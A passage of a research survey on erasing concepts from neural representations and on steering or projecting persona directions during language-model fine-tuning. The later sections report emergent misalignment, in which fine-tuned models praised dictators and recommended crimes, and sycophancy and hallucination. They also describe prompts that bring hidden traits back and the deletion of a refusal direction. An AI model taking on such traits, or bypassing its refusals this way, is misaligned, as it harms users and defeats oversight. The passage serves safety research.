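- The final layer stays frozen. Take a classifier that predicts y from the sign of h₁ + 4h₂, and so relies mostly on z. After LEACE, this sum is about −0.25s, so the predictions reverse and accuracy falls to 34%. After SPLINCE it is 11.7s, and accuracy is 66%.
- Training penalises large weights. LEACE can leave so little of the task signal that the final layer would need large weights to use it.

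Holstege and colleagues tested the second case on biographies, where the task was to predict whether the person was a professor and the concept was gender. They fine-tuned BERT, applied each eraser to the last layer, refitted that layer with a penalty, and tested the model on data in which gender and the label were uncorrelated. As the correlation in the training data grew, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL in average and worst-group accuracy. When gender and the label agreed 90% of the time, LEACE kept 7% of the squared task covariance, and SAL kept 0.1%. When the penalty was very small, the methods had indistinguishable accuracies, as the theorem predicts.

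With all 28 professions and their natural correlations, SPLINCE had no advantage over LEACE. After refitting, accuracy was about 81.6% with either method. The recognition gap was 13.3 with SPLINCE and 13.1 with LEACE, compared with 14.2 for the original vectors. The two methods were also nearly equal with the final layer frozen.

A language model's final layer usually stays frozen, because refitting it takes a lot of compute. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured how much more likely "he" was than "she" as the next word. They wanted to erase stereotypes about professions but keep facts about gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" change when a profession's stereotype or factual score rises by one unit, where a factor of 1 means no effect.

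| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect. In the two Llama 2 models, SPLINCE raised the factual effect well above its original level, perhaps through the kind of amplification in the worked example.

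In a second test, the models had to work out which of two people a pronoun referred to. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of three models, but its performance declined as Holstege and colleagues applied it to more layers. They acknowledge having no theory of when preserving the task covariance should help.

The conflict that He and colleagues proved also applies to SPLINCE. It keeps the linear task signal by design, so when concept and task are correlated, it must leave the concept linearly readable among examples with the same label. On the X-rays, its results for retrained linear classifiers and attackers were within 0.009 of those for LEACE.

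## Whether removal made classifiers more robust and fairer

Removing a concept has made some classifiers much more robust and fairer. But when researchers had concept labels for all the training examples, giving more weight to examples with rare combinations of class and concept usually worked about as well or better.

### Estimating the task and the concept together

INLP, R-LACE and LEACE look only at z when they choose what to delete, so they also delete part of the task when y and z are correlated. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, estimate both at once. Their method, JSE, works on the output of a finished encoder:

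1. Fit two logistic probes together, one for y and one for z, and require their weight vectors to be perpendicular.
2. Project out the task direction and fit both probes again. Repeat until no task direction is left, so that the remaining concept direction is perpendicular to every task direction found.
3. Delete that concept direction from the original vectors and look for another.
4. Stop when a new direction fails either of two tests. It must predict z better than a constant guess does, and it must predict z better than it predicts y.

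The tests weight the four combinations of y and z equally. Otherwise, a direction that encodes the background would also seem to predict the bird, because most birds appear on their usual background.

In the previous section's worked example, h is (y, z) plus noise, and the labels agree 90% of the time. When the probes are fitted separately, the task probe puts some positive weight on h₂ and the concept probe puts some on h₁, so the two vectors cannot be perpendicular. JSE's perpendicularity constraint makes these two effects cancel, and the task probe lines up exactly with h₁ and the concept probe with h₂. JSE then deletes h₂, and accuracy stays at 97.7%, compared with 66% after LEACE. The effects cancel exactly only because the two features are equally strong and perpendicular, which real encoders do not guarantee.

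Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned image networks and BERT on data in which y and z were correlated to varying degrees. They then applied each method to the last layer, refitted a linear classifier, and tested it on data without the correlation. For MultiNLI, the concept was whether the second sentence ended with two exclamation marks. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

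| Dataset, agreement in training | Ordinary | Linear adversary | INLP | R-LACE | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 50% | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Waterbirds, 70% | 83.6 | 83.0 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| Waterbirds, 80% | 81.7 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 88.8 |
| Waterbirds, 90% | 72.4 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 57.4 | 61.1 | 87.8 |
| CelebA, 50% | 81.3 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
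| CelebA, 70% | 76.0 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 80.0 |
| CelebA, 80% | 63.8 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 78.7 |
| CelebA, 90% | 55.3 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 59.6 | 74.4 |
| MultiNLI, 50% | 81.5 | – | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| MultiNLI, 70% | 75.8 | – | 76.5 | 72.2 | 75.4 | 76.5 |
| MultiNLI, 80% | 65.3 | – | 57.6 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 70.9 |
| MultiNLI, 90% | 49.7 | – | 48.1 | 61.2 | 67.6 | 63.4 |

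With 90% agreement, JSE raised worst-group accuracy by 14 to 19 points on all three datasets. LEACE raised it by 18 points on MultiNLI, more than JSE did, but lowered it by 11 points on Waterbirds.

On Waterbirds, LEACE went wrong by reversing the accuracy gap between groups, as it did in the worked example. At 90% agreement, the ordinary classifier scored 98% and 92% on the two groups where bird and background match, and 77% and 73% on the two where they don't. After LEACE, it scored 61% and 79% on the matching groups and 91% and 95% on the others. JSE scored between 89% and 92% on all four groups. LEACE also reversed the gap on MultiNLI, but ordinary training had left the rare groups at about 52%, so accuracy on the worst group still improved.

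JSE also did well on Kumar and colleagues' test of whether a method harms a classifier that already ignores the concept. Holstege and colleagues trained BERT only on sentences without the exclamation marks, then applied each method. Only JSE caused no loss of accuracy. But when they trained BERT on sentences with and without the marks, JSE removed the concept only partly. At 90% agreement, the classifier still scored 94% and 88% on the common groups and 74% and 63% on the rare ones. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes the two concepts overlap in BERT's vectors, which would violate the assumption that they lie at right angles.

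### Compared with reweighting

Holstege and colleagues compared JSE with four methods that do not change the representation. Each method refitted only the last layer of the same fine-tuned model, so encoder quality did not differ. Balanced weighting weights the examples so that every combination of y and z counts equally. Balanced subsampling discards examples until every combination has as many as the smallest. The other two are group DRO and Just Train Twice, which trains one classifier and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. Just Train Twice needs concept labels only for the validation data, while the other three also need them for the training data.

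| Method | Waterbirds, 90% | Waterbirds, 95% | CelebA, 90% | CelebA, 95% | MultiNLI, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 87.8 | 83.3 | 74.4 | 71.1 | 63.4 |
| Balanced weighting | 87.6 | 86.4 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 68.8 |
| Balanced subsampling | 78.3 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 74.6 | 65.1 |
| Group DRO | 85.9 | 85.1 | 75.8 | 69.4 | 64.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.9 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 50.2 | 55.2 |

Balanced weighting matched JSE in one column and beat it in the other four. JSE needs examples that break the correlation in order to tell the two subspaces apart, and there are few such examples at 95% agreement.

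Removal has an advantage when concept labels are scarce. In another experiment, Holstege and colleagues had concept labels for only 500 to 1,500 images. Balanced weighting could train the classifier only on those images, but JSE could use them to find the concept directions and then train the classifier on the whole dataset. With 500 labels, JSE had slightly better worst-group accuracy than balanced weighting on Waterbirds and better accuracy on CelebA. With 1,000 or more, balanced weighting again did better on CelebA, though results there varied a lot between runs.

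Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining also needs fewer labels, because only the validation data used to refit the final layer need them. They refit the layer on ten balanced subsets of those data and average the weights. Their comparison covers four datasets, including CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the concept is whether a comment mentions a particular group, such as Muslims. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

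| Method | Concept labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Balanced subsampling | Training and validation | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

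Last-layer retraining performs about as well as group DRO while using far fewer labels. By comparison, Deep Concept Removal gained a few points on CelebA but lost many points on Waterbirds.

Retraining the last layer can only work if the encoder has learned the task features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, above a second picture that the network had to classify. When the digit predicted the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new linear classifier on the encoder's features could recover the second picture's class almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When the digit predicted the class in every training image, this still worked if the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for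 Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

All the methods in that table also benefited from having their settings chosen on a validation set with many examples of the rare groups. Delzer and Bender argue that this overestimates how robust the methods would be in practice. In their 2026 comparison, which includes group DRO and last-layer retraining, data are scarce and the validation set has the same strong correlation as the training set. Under these conditions, adding altered images worked most consistently.

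Another recent paper, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, penalises the network's embeddings during training and does not rely on a projection afterwards. It reports the highest worst-group accuracy among the methods it compares, 74.0% on CivilComments and 76.8% on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI figure is below the 77.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues list for group DRO, so small leads in such comparisons may depend on the settings.

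### Did less leakage mean smaller gaps?

Shen and colleagues compared eight methods on the biographies, and the one that hid gender best was the least fair. Their results on tweets are more favourable to removal. Race and sentiment were correlated in the training tweets, with 80% agreement, but not in the test tweets. The recognition gap below is 100 minus their fairness score.

| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Recognition gap | Attacker's accuracy on race |
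|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.3% | 38.8 | 87.9% |
| *Removal* | | | |
| INLP | 73.3% | 14.4 | 86.7% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 75.6% | 9.6 | 78.8% |
| Contrastive, all tweets | 75.8% | 11.9 | 54.2% |
| Contrastive, within each sentiment | 74.1% | 15.9 | 80.1% |
| *Reweighting or balancing* | | | |
| Adjusted sampling (FairBatch) | 75.1% | 9.4 | 88.4% |
| Group-weighted loss | 75.2% | 9.9 | 85.7% |
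| Race as an extra input, balanced training | 76.2% | 9.9 | 100% |

The contrastive methods, which Shen and colleagues introduced, pull together the vectors of tweets with the same sentiment and mix the vectors of the two racial groups. Every removal method more than halved the gap. Accuracy also rose, because a classifier that relies on race makes mistakes on the balanced test tweets. On the biographies, the adversaries had the smallest gap of any method. So removal can make a classifier fairer, but the three reweighting methods did equally well on the tweets, even though an attacker could still predict race from the vectors about as well as before, or perfectly.

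The comparison is limited because Shen and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best balance of accuracy and fairness, so a method might have hidden more information with other settings. But they ran all the methods with the same software, described in *fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022), so differences in code are unlikely to explain the results.

Han and colleagues had found a similar mismatch on tweets a year earlier. INLP reduced a linear attacker's accuracy from 85.6% to 66.6% but narrowed the recognition gap only from 31.8 to 25.1 points. Their diverse adversaries barely hid race from that attacker but cut the gap to 8.4 points. An attacker given only the classifier's output was 66.2% accurate with INLP and 61.1% accurate with the diverse adversaries. Leakage from the output was therefore a better guide to fairness here than leakage from h, as expected, because the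 gap depends only on the output.

Balancing addresses the gap more directly. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) proposes a training objective and shows that it is a proxy for equal opportunity, the requirement that the classifier recognise true members of each class at the same rate in both groups. Hiding z from h serves the same aim only indirectly and can reduce accuracy. In tests on census data, Zhao and Gordon found that adversarial training brought the two groups' error rates closer together, but that making it too strong raised the overall error rate.

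A fair representation also cannot guarantee fair classifiers wherever people use it, as *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves. Unless a representation gives everyone the same vector, someone in one group must have a different vector from someone in the other. In a population made up only of people like these two, a classifier that separates the vectors violates demographic parity by accepting all of one group and none of the other. Real populations differ less drastically, but a representation that is fair for one pool of applicants can still be unfair for the next. For equalised odds, the paper proves that no representation can support accurate classifiers for two substantially different tasks and also guarantee that every classifier built on it is fair for both. This limits the plan of Madras and colleagues to sell representations to buyers with unknown intentions.

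### Debiased BERT models in which the bias is easier to find

Fine-tuning can make BERT more robust while making its bias easier to extract. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied language inference models that tend to answer that the premise implies the hypothesis whenever the two sentences share their words. That rule fails on pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

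The debiasing methods they tested do not try to erase anything. They train a weak model that picks up the bias and use its predictions to reduce the influence of examples that the bias alone can solve. One method, debiased focal loss, uses the loss

−(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m,

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01, while one to which it gives only 30% has a weight of 0.49.

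Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a linear probe to tell whether all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. They divided the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers without the probe by the number needed with it. The higher this ratio, called compression, the easier the bias is to extract. On MultiNLI, compression was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.9 after debiasing with one version of the focal loss. Accuracy on pairs where word overlap is misleading rose from 38.9% to 74.0%. Raising γ made the bias even easier to extract.

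Robustness correlated positively with the extractability of the bias in six of seven combinations of bias and dataset, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76, and negatively in the other (−0.26). These coefficients are rough because each comes from only six to eight models. There were also exceptions within datasets, such as two methods on SNLI that improved accuracy on the misleading pairs but made word overlap slightly harder to extract. The experiments therefore show that a model can become more robust without removing the bias, but not that it must strengthen the bias to do so. The general pattern may arise because a network must detect word overlap to learn when it is misleading.

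### Debiasing before fine-tuning

If a developer removes a concept from a language encoder and then fine-tunes the whole encoder, the classifier can relearn the concept from the fine-tuning data. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, using RoBERTa to classify the biographies and to label Wikipedia comments as toxic or not.

Researchers estimated a bias subspace and projected it out of RoBERTa's word embeddings before fine-tuning. As intended, this made the model associate occupations less strongly with "he" or "she". But after fine-tuning, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even when they subtracted 50 times the standard amount, the gender gaps across occupations correlated at 0.96 with those of the unmodified model.

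These gaps hardly depended on the pre-trained weights. A RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same biographies from random initial weights was less accurate than the pre-trained model (80.4% against 86.3%), but the two models' gaps had a correlation of 0.93. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's recognition rate to men's. Reducing the model's prior association by as much as the projection did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Prior bias mattered somewhat more for the toxic comments, where adding noise to the embeddings or starting from random weights modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases.

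Balancing the fine-tuning data has had mixed results. Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, but the gaps in the pre-trained model hardly changed. The remaining texts still described men and women differently. Shen and colleagues had narrowed the gaps on the same task by reweighting, but they kept BERT frozen and trained only the layers above it.

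An intervention before fine-tuning can last if it changes how the model performs a task. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tunes an encoder on one or more tasks, such as hate speech detection and occupation prediction, with a penalty for bias. It then replaces the final layer and fine-tunes the whole model on another task without the penalty. Steed and colleagues acknowledge that this intermediate step can reduce bias in the later task. The step trains the encoder to rely less on the concept when classifying, whereas their projection only changed the word embeddings that the encoder started from.

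Prior bias also matters more when there is no fine-tuning to overwrite it. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* studies generative models such as Mistral and Falcon, which users adapt to a task through prompts. Unlike in fine-tuned encoders, the gender biases of the pre-trained models carried over to the prompted models.

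## Removing or adding concept directions while fine-tuning language models

A language model can learn from its fine-tuning data a trait that its developers never labelled and did not want. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that most of this "emergent misalignment" disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course.

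To counter such a trait, developers can either project its concept direction out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, or add the direction throughout fine-tuning and stop adding it at deployment. Both methods have greatly reduced unwanted traits in some experiments, but both can also keep the model from learning what the developers wanted to teach it.

### Finding the direction

Many of these experiments use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of their work, describes an automated procedure that needs only the name of a trait and a description of it. Grant and colleagues, who reused the procedure, give these steps:

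1. The model answers a set of questions twice, once under a prompt such as "You are an evil assistant" and once under "You are a helpful assistant".
2. A second model scores every answer for the trait from 0 to 100. A pair of answers stays in the set only if the first scores at least 50 and the second scores less.
3. For each layer, the researchers average the activations over the words of the answers and subtract the second average from the first.

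Adding the resulting "evil" vector to a model's activations makes it write about unethical acts, and adding the "hallucination" vector makes it invent facts.

The two sets of answers differ in content as well as in character, so the vector may reflect both. Nadaf avoided this by having the model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Any difference between the two readings must therefore come from the described speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference for each of four unrelated subjects, including code and sports. Before any fine-tuning on bad data, these sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

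Concept directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set, each with its own direction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, searched more than 60,000 features for those that cause misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice and picked out the features whose activity changed most. They then tested whether adding a feature's direction made the original model misbehave and whether subtracting it repaired the fine-tuned one. They kept the 20 features with the strongest effects that still left the text coherent.

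### When projection is the same as LEACE

Deleting a persona vector's direction is the mean projection described earlier. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that this is exactly LEACE when the activations are standardised, so that every entry has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two entries are correlated. The formula for a binary concept shows why. With μ = 0 and Σ equal to the identity matrix, β = Σ⁻¹c is simply c, and LEACE becomes

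r(h) = h − c (c · h) / (c · c).

This is mean projection, because c points along the difference between the two averages.

Real activations are not standardised, so mean projection changes them more than LEACE would. It also removes the component along the direction that all the activations share, whereas LEACE preserves their overall average. The averages come from the prompted answers, so neither method's guarantee extends to the fine-tuning data.

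Adding the direction shifts every vector equally, so a probe can still recover any information it could before. If adding the direction protects a model, it must do so by changing what the model learns.

### Steering during and after training

Chen and colleagues tested persona vectors on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination. They built fine-tuning sets that produce these traits. Some contain only mistakes, and training on wrong answers to maths problems made the models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucinate. The further fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a persona vector, the more strongly the model tended to show the corresponding trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which builds on the maths result, describes this correlation as strong.

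Subtracting the vector whenever the model generated text, after it had learned the trait, suppressed the trait but lowered scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning, also limited the trait, with little or no drop in MMLU scores.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi measured whether a steered model still learns its new task, which MMLU does not test. They taught Qwen 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each in 20 phrasings, and found that learning new facts made it hallucinate more. Preventative steering and steering after training could each bring hallucination back to its original level, but steering after training lowered accuracy on the new facts much more. That accuracy was about 6% before fine-tuning and 93% after it. It fell to 79% with preventative steering and to 37%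 with steering after training.

### Why adding a trait can prevent it

Anthropic compares preventative steering to a vaccine. If the added vector already supplies the trait, the model can fit the training data without changing its own character.

In a simple example, let a be the language model's own activation along the trait direction, starting at 0. Steering adds ε during training. Suppose the training data fit best when the total activation, a + ε, is 3, so the loss is ½(a + ε − 3)². Training moves a to 3 − ε, which is the activation that remains when steering is removed at deployment.

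| Amount added (ε) | Loss at the start | a after training |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 |
| 7 | 8 | −4 |

When ε = 3, the vector supplies exactly as much of the trait as fitting the data requires, so training does not push the model to change. When ε is larger, the vector supplies too much, so training pushes the model's own activation below its starting value.

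Subtracting the vector during training should instead make the trait worse. Nadaf reports such a result from *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026). Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misaligned direction during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt ran each version only once.

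Projection would keep both a and the total at 0 in this model. The loss would stay at 4.5, so training would still push the network to express the trait through other directions, as with the fixed projections described earlier.

### Preventative steering and inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting supplies the trait through a written instruction, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which the developer adds to each fine-tuning example and drops at deployment. Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), and Wichers and colleagues introduced the method at about the same time. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later study found the method cut the misalignment that models developed from cheating on their training tasks by 75% to 90% in production training.

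Grant and colleagues found that the two methods act differently, although they look alike. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" answers, using either steering at ε = 2 or one of three prompts picked at random for each example. They chose these settings so that the two methods would have similar side effects. When the evil answers were also in capital letters, a harmless habit, the model learned to write about half its text in capitals with either method.

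| | No defence | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" score after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Same, for a model that was already evil, compared with no defence | | −61.0 | −0.7 |
| Training signal along the "evil" vector at the start | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Loss on the training data at the start | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| Change in the model's own activation along the vector | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |

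The training signal is the cosine between the vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations, so a positive value means training strengthens the trait. Steering reversed the signal, while prompting moved it close to zero. The reversal and the large effect of steering on a model that was already evil both fit the lower rows of the simple model.

The loss is harder to square with the vaccine explanation. Prompting lowered it, as one would expect if the prompt accounts for the evil answers in advance. Steering lowered it only at small doses, with a minimum at ε = 0.75, yet the protection kept improving. The "evil" score was 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. The two measurements are connected, because the same vector v enters at every position t in the text, and the chain rule gives

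dL/dε = Σₜ ∇L(hₜ) · v.

The loss therefore stops falling at the dose where the total training signal along v changes sign. At higher doses, the vector supplies more of the trait than fitting the data requires, so training moves the model away from the trait. At the doses that protect best, steering thus reverses the pressure to learn the trait rather than only removing it.

Grant and colleagues also altered the training signal without steering. When they forced the signal to weaken the trait at every layer, the "evil" score after one epoch was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they forced it to strengthen the trait, even a model trained on harmless answers scored 97.7. But when they only deleted the signal along the vector, the score was still 89.6, so the model can learn to be evil through other directions. Deleting the signal during preventative steering weakened the protection, raising the score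 from 23.6 to 43.2, but deleting it during inoculation prompting made no difference. Most of the effect of prompting, and part of the effect of steering, therefore remains unexplained.

The size of the shift in the signal also doesn't predict which method works better. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering shifted the signal more than prompting did, but the "evil" score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with prompting. Prompting results depend heavily on the number of prompts. In sycophancy tests, a single fixed prompt reduced the score to 5.6 on average, compared with 41.1 for a set of three and 94.1 with no defence.

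### Prompts that bring the trait back

A model might also not show a trait during testing because it learned to show it only in the training context. Grant and colleagues found that this cannot be the whole explanation, because random vectors and neutral prompts gave almost no protection. It is part of the explanation, though, because changing the system prompt between training and testing removed most of the evil behaviour that remained after either defence.

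For inoculation prompting, this means the trait can return. Riché and colleagues found that prompts resembling the training prompt could bring back misaligned answers even when they had the opposite meaning, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the closer a new prompt brings the model's activations to those of the training context, the more strongly the behaviour returns. Similarity in wording or meaning predicted the behaviour's return less well. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces the description of the trait with an invented token that the model learns before fine-tuning, but prompts with similar cues still brought misalignment back.

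Riché and colleagues proposed replacing the prompt with trained weights. They train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait, freeze it, and keep it attached while a second adapter learns the task. They then discard the first adapter. In three tests where inoculation prompting had left such triggers, they found no new ones with the basic version of this method, but they did find some with versions that kept more of the wanted behaviour.

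### Hallucination and refusals

Preventative steering has worked poorly against hallucination in some tests. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the hallucination score on Qwen2.5-7B only from 99.3 to 86.0, although it strongly reversed the training signal. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, which tests three models, found that hallucination stayed at 70% or above even at the highest dose. Chen and Arditi may have succeeded with new facts because their problem was easier. Their facts were true and raised hallucination only as a side effect, whereas the other two experiments used data meant to teach it. Chen and Arditi also steered at every layer instead of one.

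The same audit found that the hallucination vector also made the models much less likely to comply with harmful requests, an effect it was not meant to have. As the vector's dose rose from 0 to 3, the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% on Qwen2.5-14B. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data probably weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have prevented much of that damage.

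Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less desirable effects. On Llama, the success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench result did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any of these series, too little to reveal the other changes. Each result comes from a single run.

### Projecting the direction out during fine-tuning

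Casademunt and colleagues introduced projection during fine-tuning in 2025, calling it concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). As Riché and colleagues describe the method, researchers first fine-tune a model and compare its activations with those of the original. They split the differences into main directions or into features from a sparse autoencoder. A person or another model then reads the texts that most strongly activate each direction or feature and decides which ones represent the unwanted concept. The researchers repeat the fine-tuning with those directions projected out, and stop projecting them out at deployment.

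Nadaf tested projecting out concept directions while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using directions found beforehand. Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Projecting out the concept directions during training lowered the rate to 0.0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions gave 27.5%. Projecting out the concept directions after fine-tuning removed only about a third of the misalignment.

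The model's score for giving the bad advice it had been trained to give also fell, from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf points out that this score uses the same alignment ratings as the main result, so any method that improves all the answers will lower it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether projection blocks misalignment in particular or prevents the model from portraying any bad character.

Blocking changes to the weights along the same directions, while leaving the activations alone, had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). This agrees with Grant and colleagues' finding that removing the training signal along the "evil" vector barely helped. One possible reason is that later layers can still read the direction and learn to respond to it more strongly.

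All of Nadaf's results come from one model, fine-tuned with LoRA, and the fine-tuning method can affect the outcome. Drake and Eberstadt found that training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code made it broadly misaligned when they used LoRA, but not when they updated all the weights.

### Penalising the features instead

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a milder constraint than projection. They let the 20 features vary but penalised any change towards misalignment. For a feature that becomes more active in misaligned models, the penalty is

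λ · ReLU(z − z₀)²,

where z is its activity in the model being trained and z₀ its activity in the original model on the same text. For features that become less active, the sign is reversed.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to give bad financial advice, and 40% of its answers to other questions became misaligned. A moderate penalty cut that share to 21%. A very strong one cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalizing the same features also reduced misalignment when the training data came from other fields. Averaged over six of these fields, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% and bad advice by only 4%. Unlike Nadaf's projection, the penalty could largely stop the trait from spreading while the model kept the narrow behaviour.

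That protection faded when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, and misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this. Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's as each word was generated removed the misalignment, so the model must have been using other features at or before that layer. They searched again and found some of these features, and penalising them as well kept misalignment lower.

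### The methods side by side

If the behaviour to keep is harmful, a method that stops the model from learning anything can look good. Riché and colleagues therefore used training data with one wanted and one unwanted trait, both of which carry over to new questions. In one of their nine tests, the model was trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, and was supposed to learn the French without becoming misaligned.

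On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave better trade-offs between the two goals than projection, but the confidence intervals were wide and the ranking changed from test to test. In the four tests on emergent misalignment, the comparison also favoured steering and prompting, because Riché and colleagues reported the best of several vectors or prompts for each but used only one version of projection. They also took projection's directions from a model trained on separate examples of the trait, unlike the original method.

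In three tests, the model could not or would not show the unwanted trait on request. The tests involved a cipher the model did not know, hate speech, and sycophancy in a model not trained to follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these tests, projection did slightly better, and preventative steering worked in two of the three.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their penalty reduced misalignment more than steering or inoculation prompting did when the model kept a similar amount of the narrow behaviour. Both this paper and Riché and colleagues' found their own new method better than older ones, so independent comparisons would be more informative. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares preventative steering with safeguards that include mixing ordinary instruction data into the fine-tuning set. It scores them on how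 well they prevent broad misalignment, allow the narrow behaviour, let the model learn harmless tasks and keep it coherent. Mixing in ordinary data did best overall when the researchers chose the examples on which an aligned and a misaligned model differed most in how well they predicted the text.

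## Which findings from classifiers hold for language models

Three findings about classifiers carry over to language models at least in part. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, a behaviour can persist after the direction that used to control it is deleted, and a measure can stop tracking a behaviour once training pushes against it. Concept removal also harmed some classifiers that had nothing to remove, but the few tests of preventative steering in language models on harmless data found no such damage.

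### Concept directions can turn

Most measurements of how directions drift during fine-tuning concern refusal. Researchers compute a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that chat models rarely refuse harmful requests once this direction is deleted. Developers want to keep refusal, but if its direction can turn during fine-tuning, the direction of an unwanted trait probably can too.

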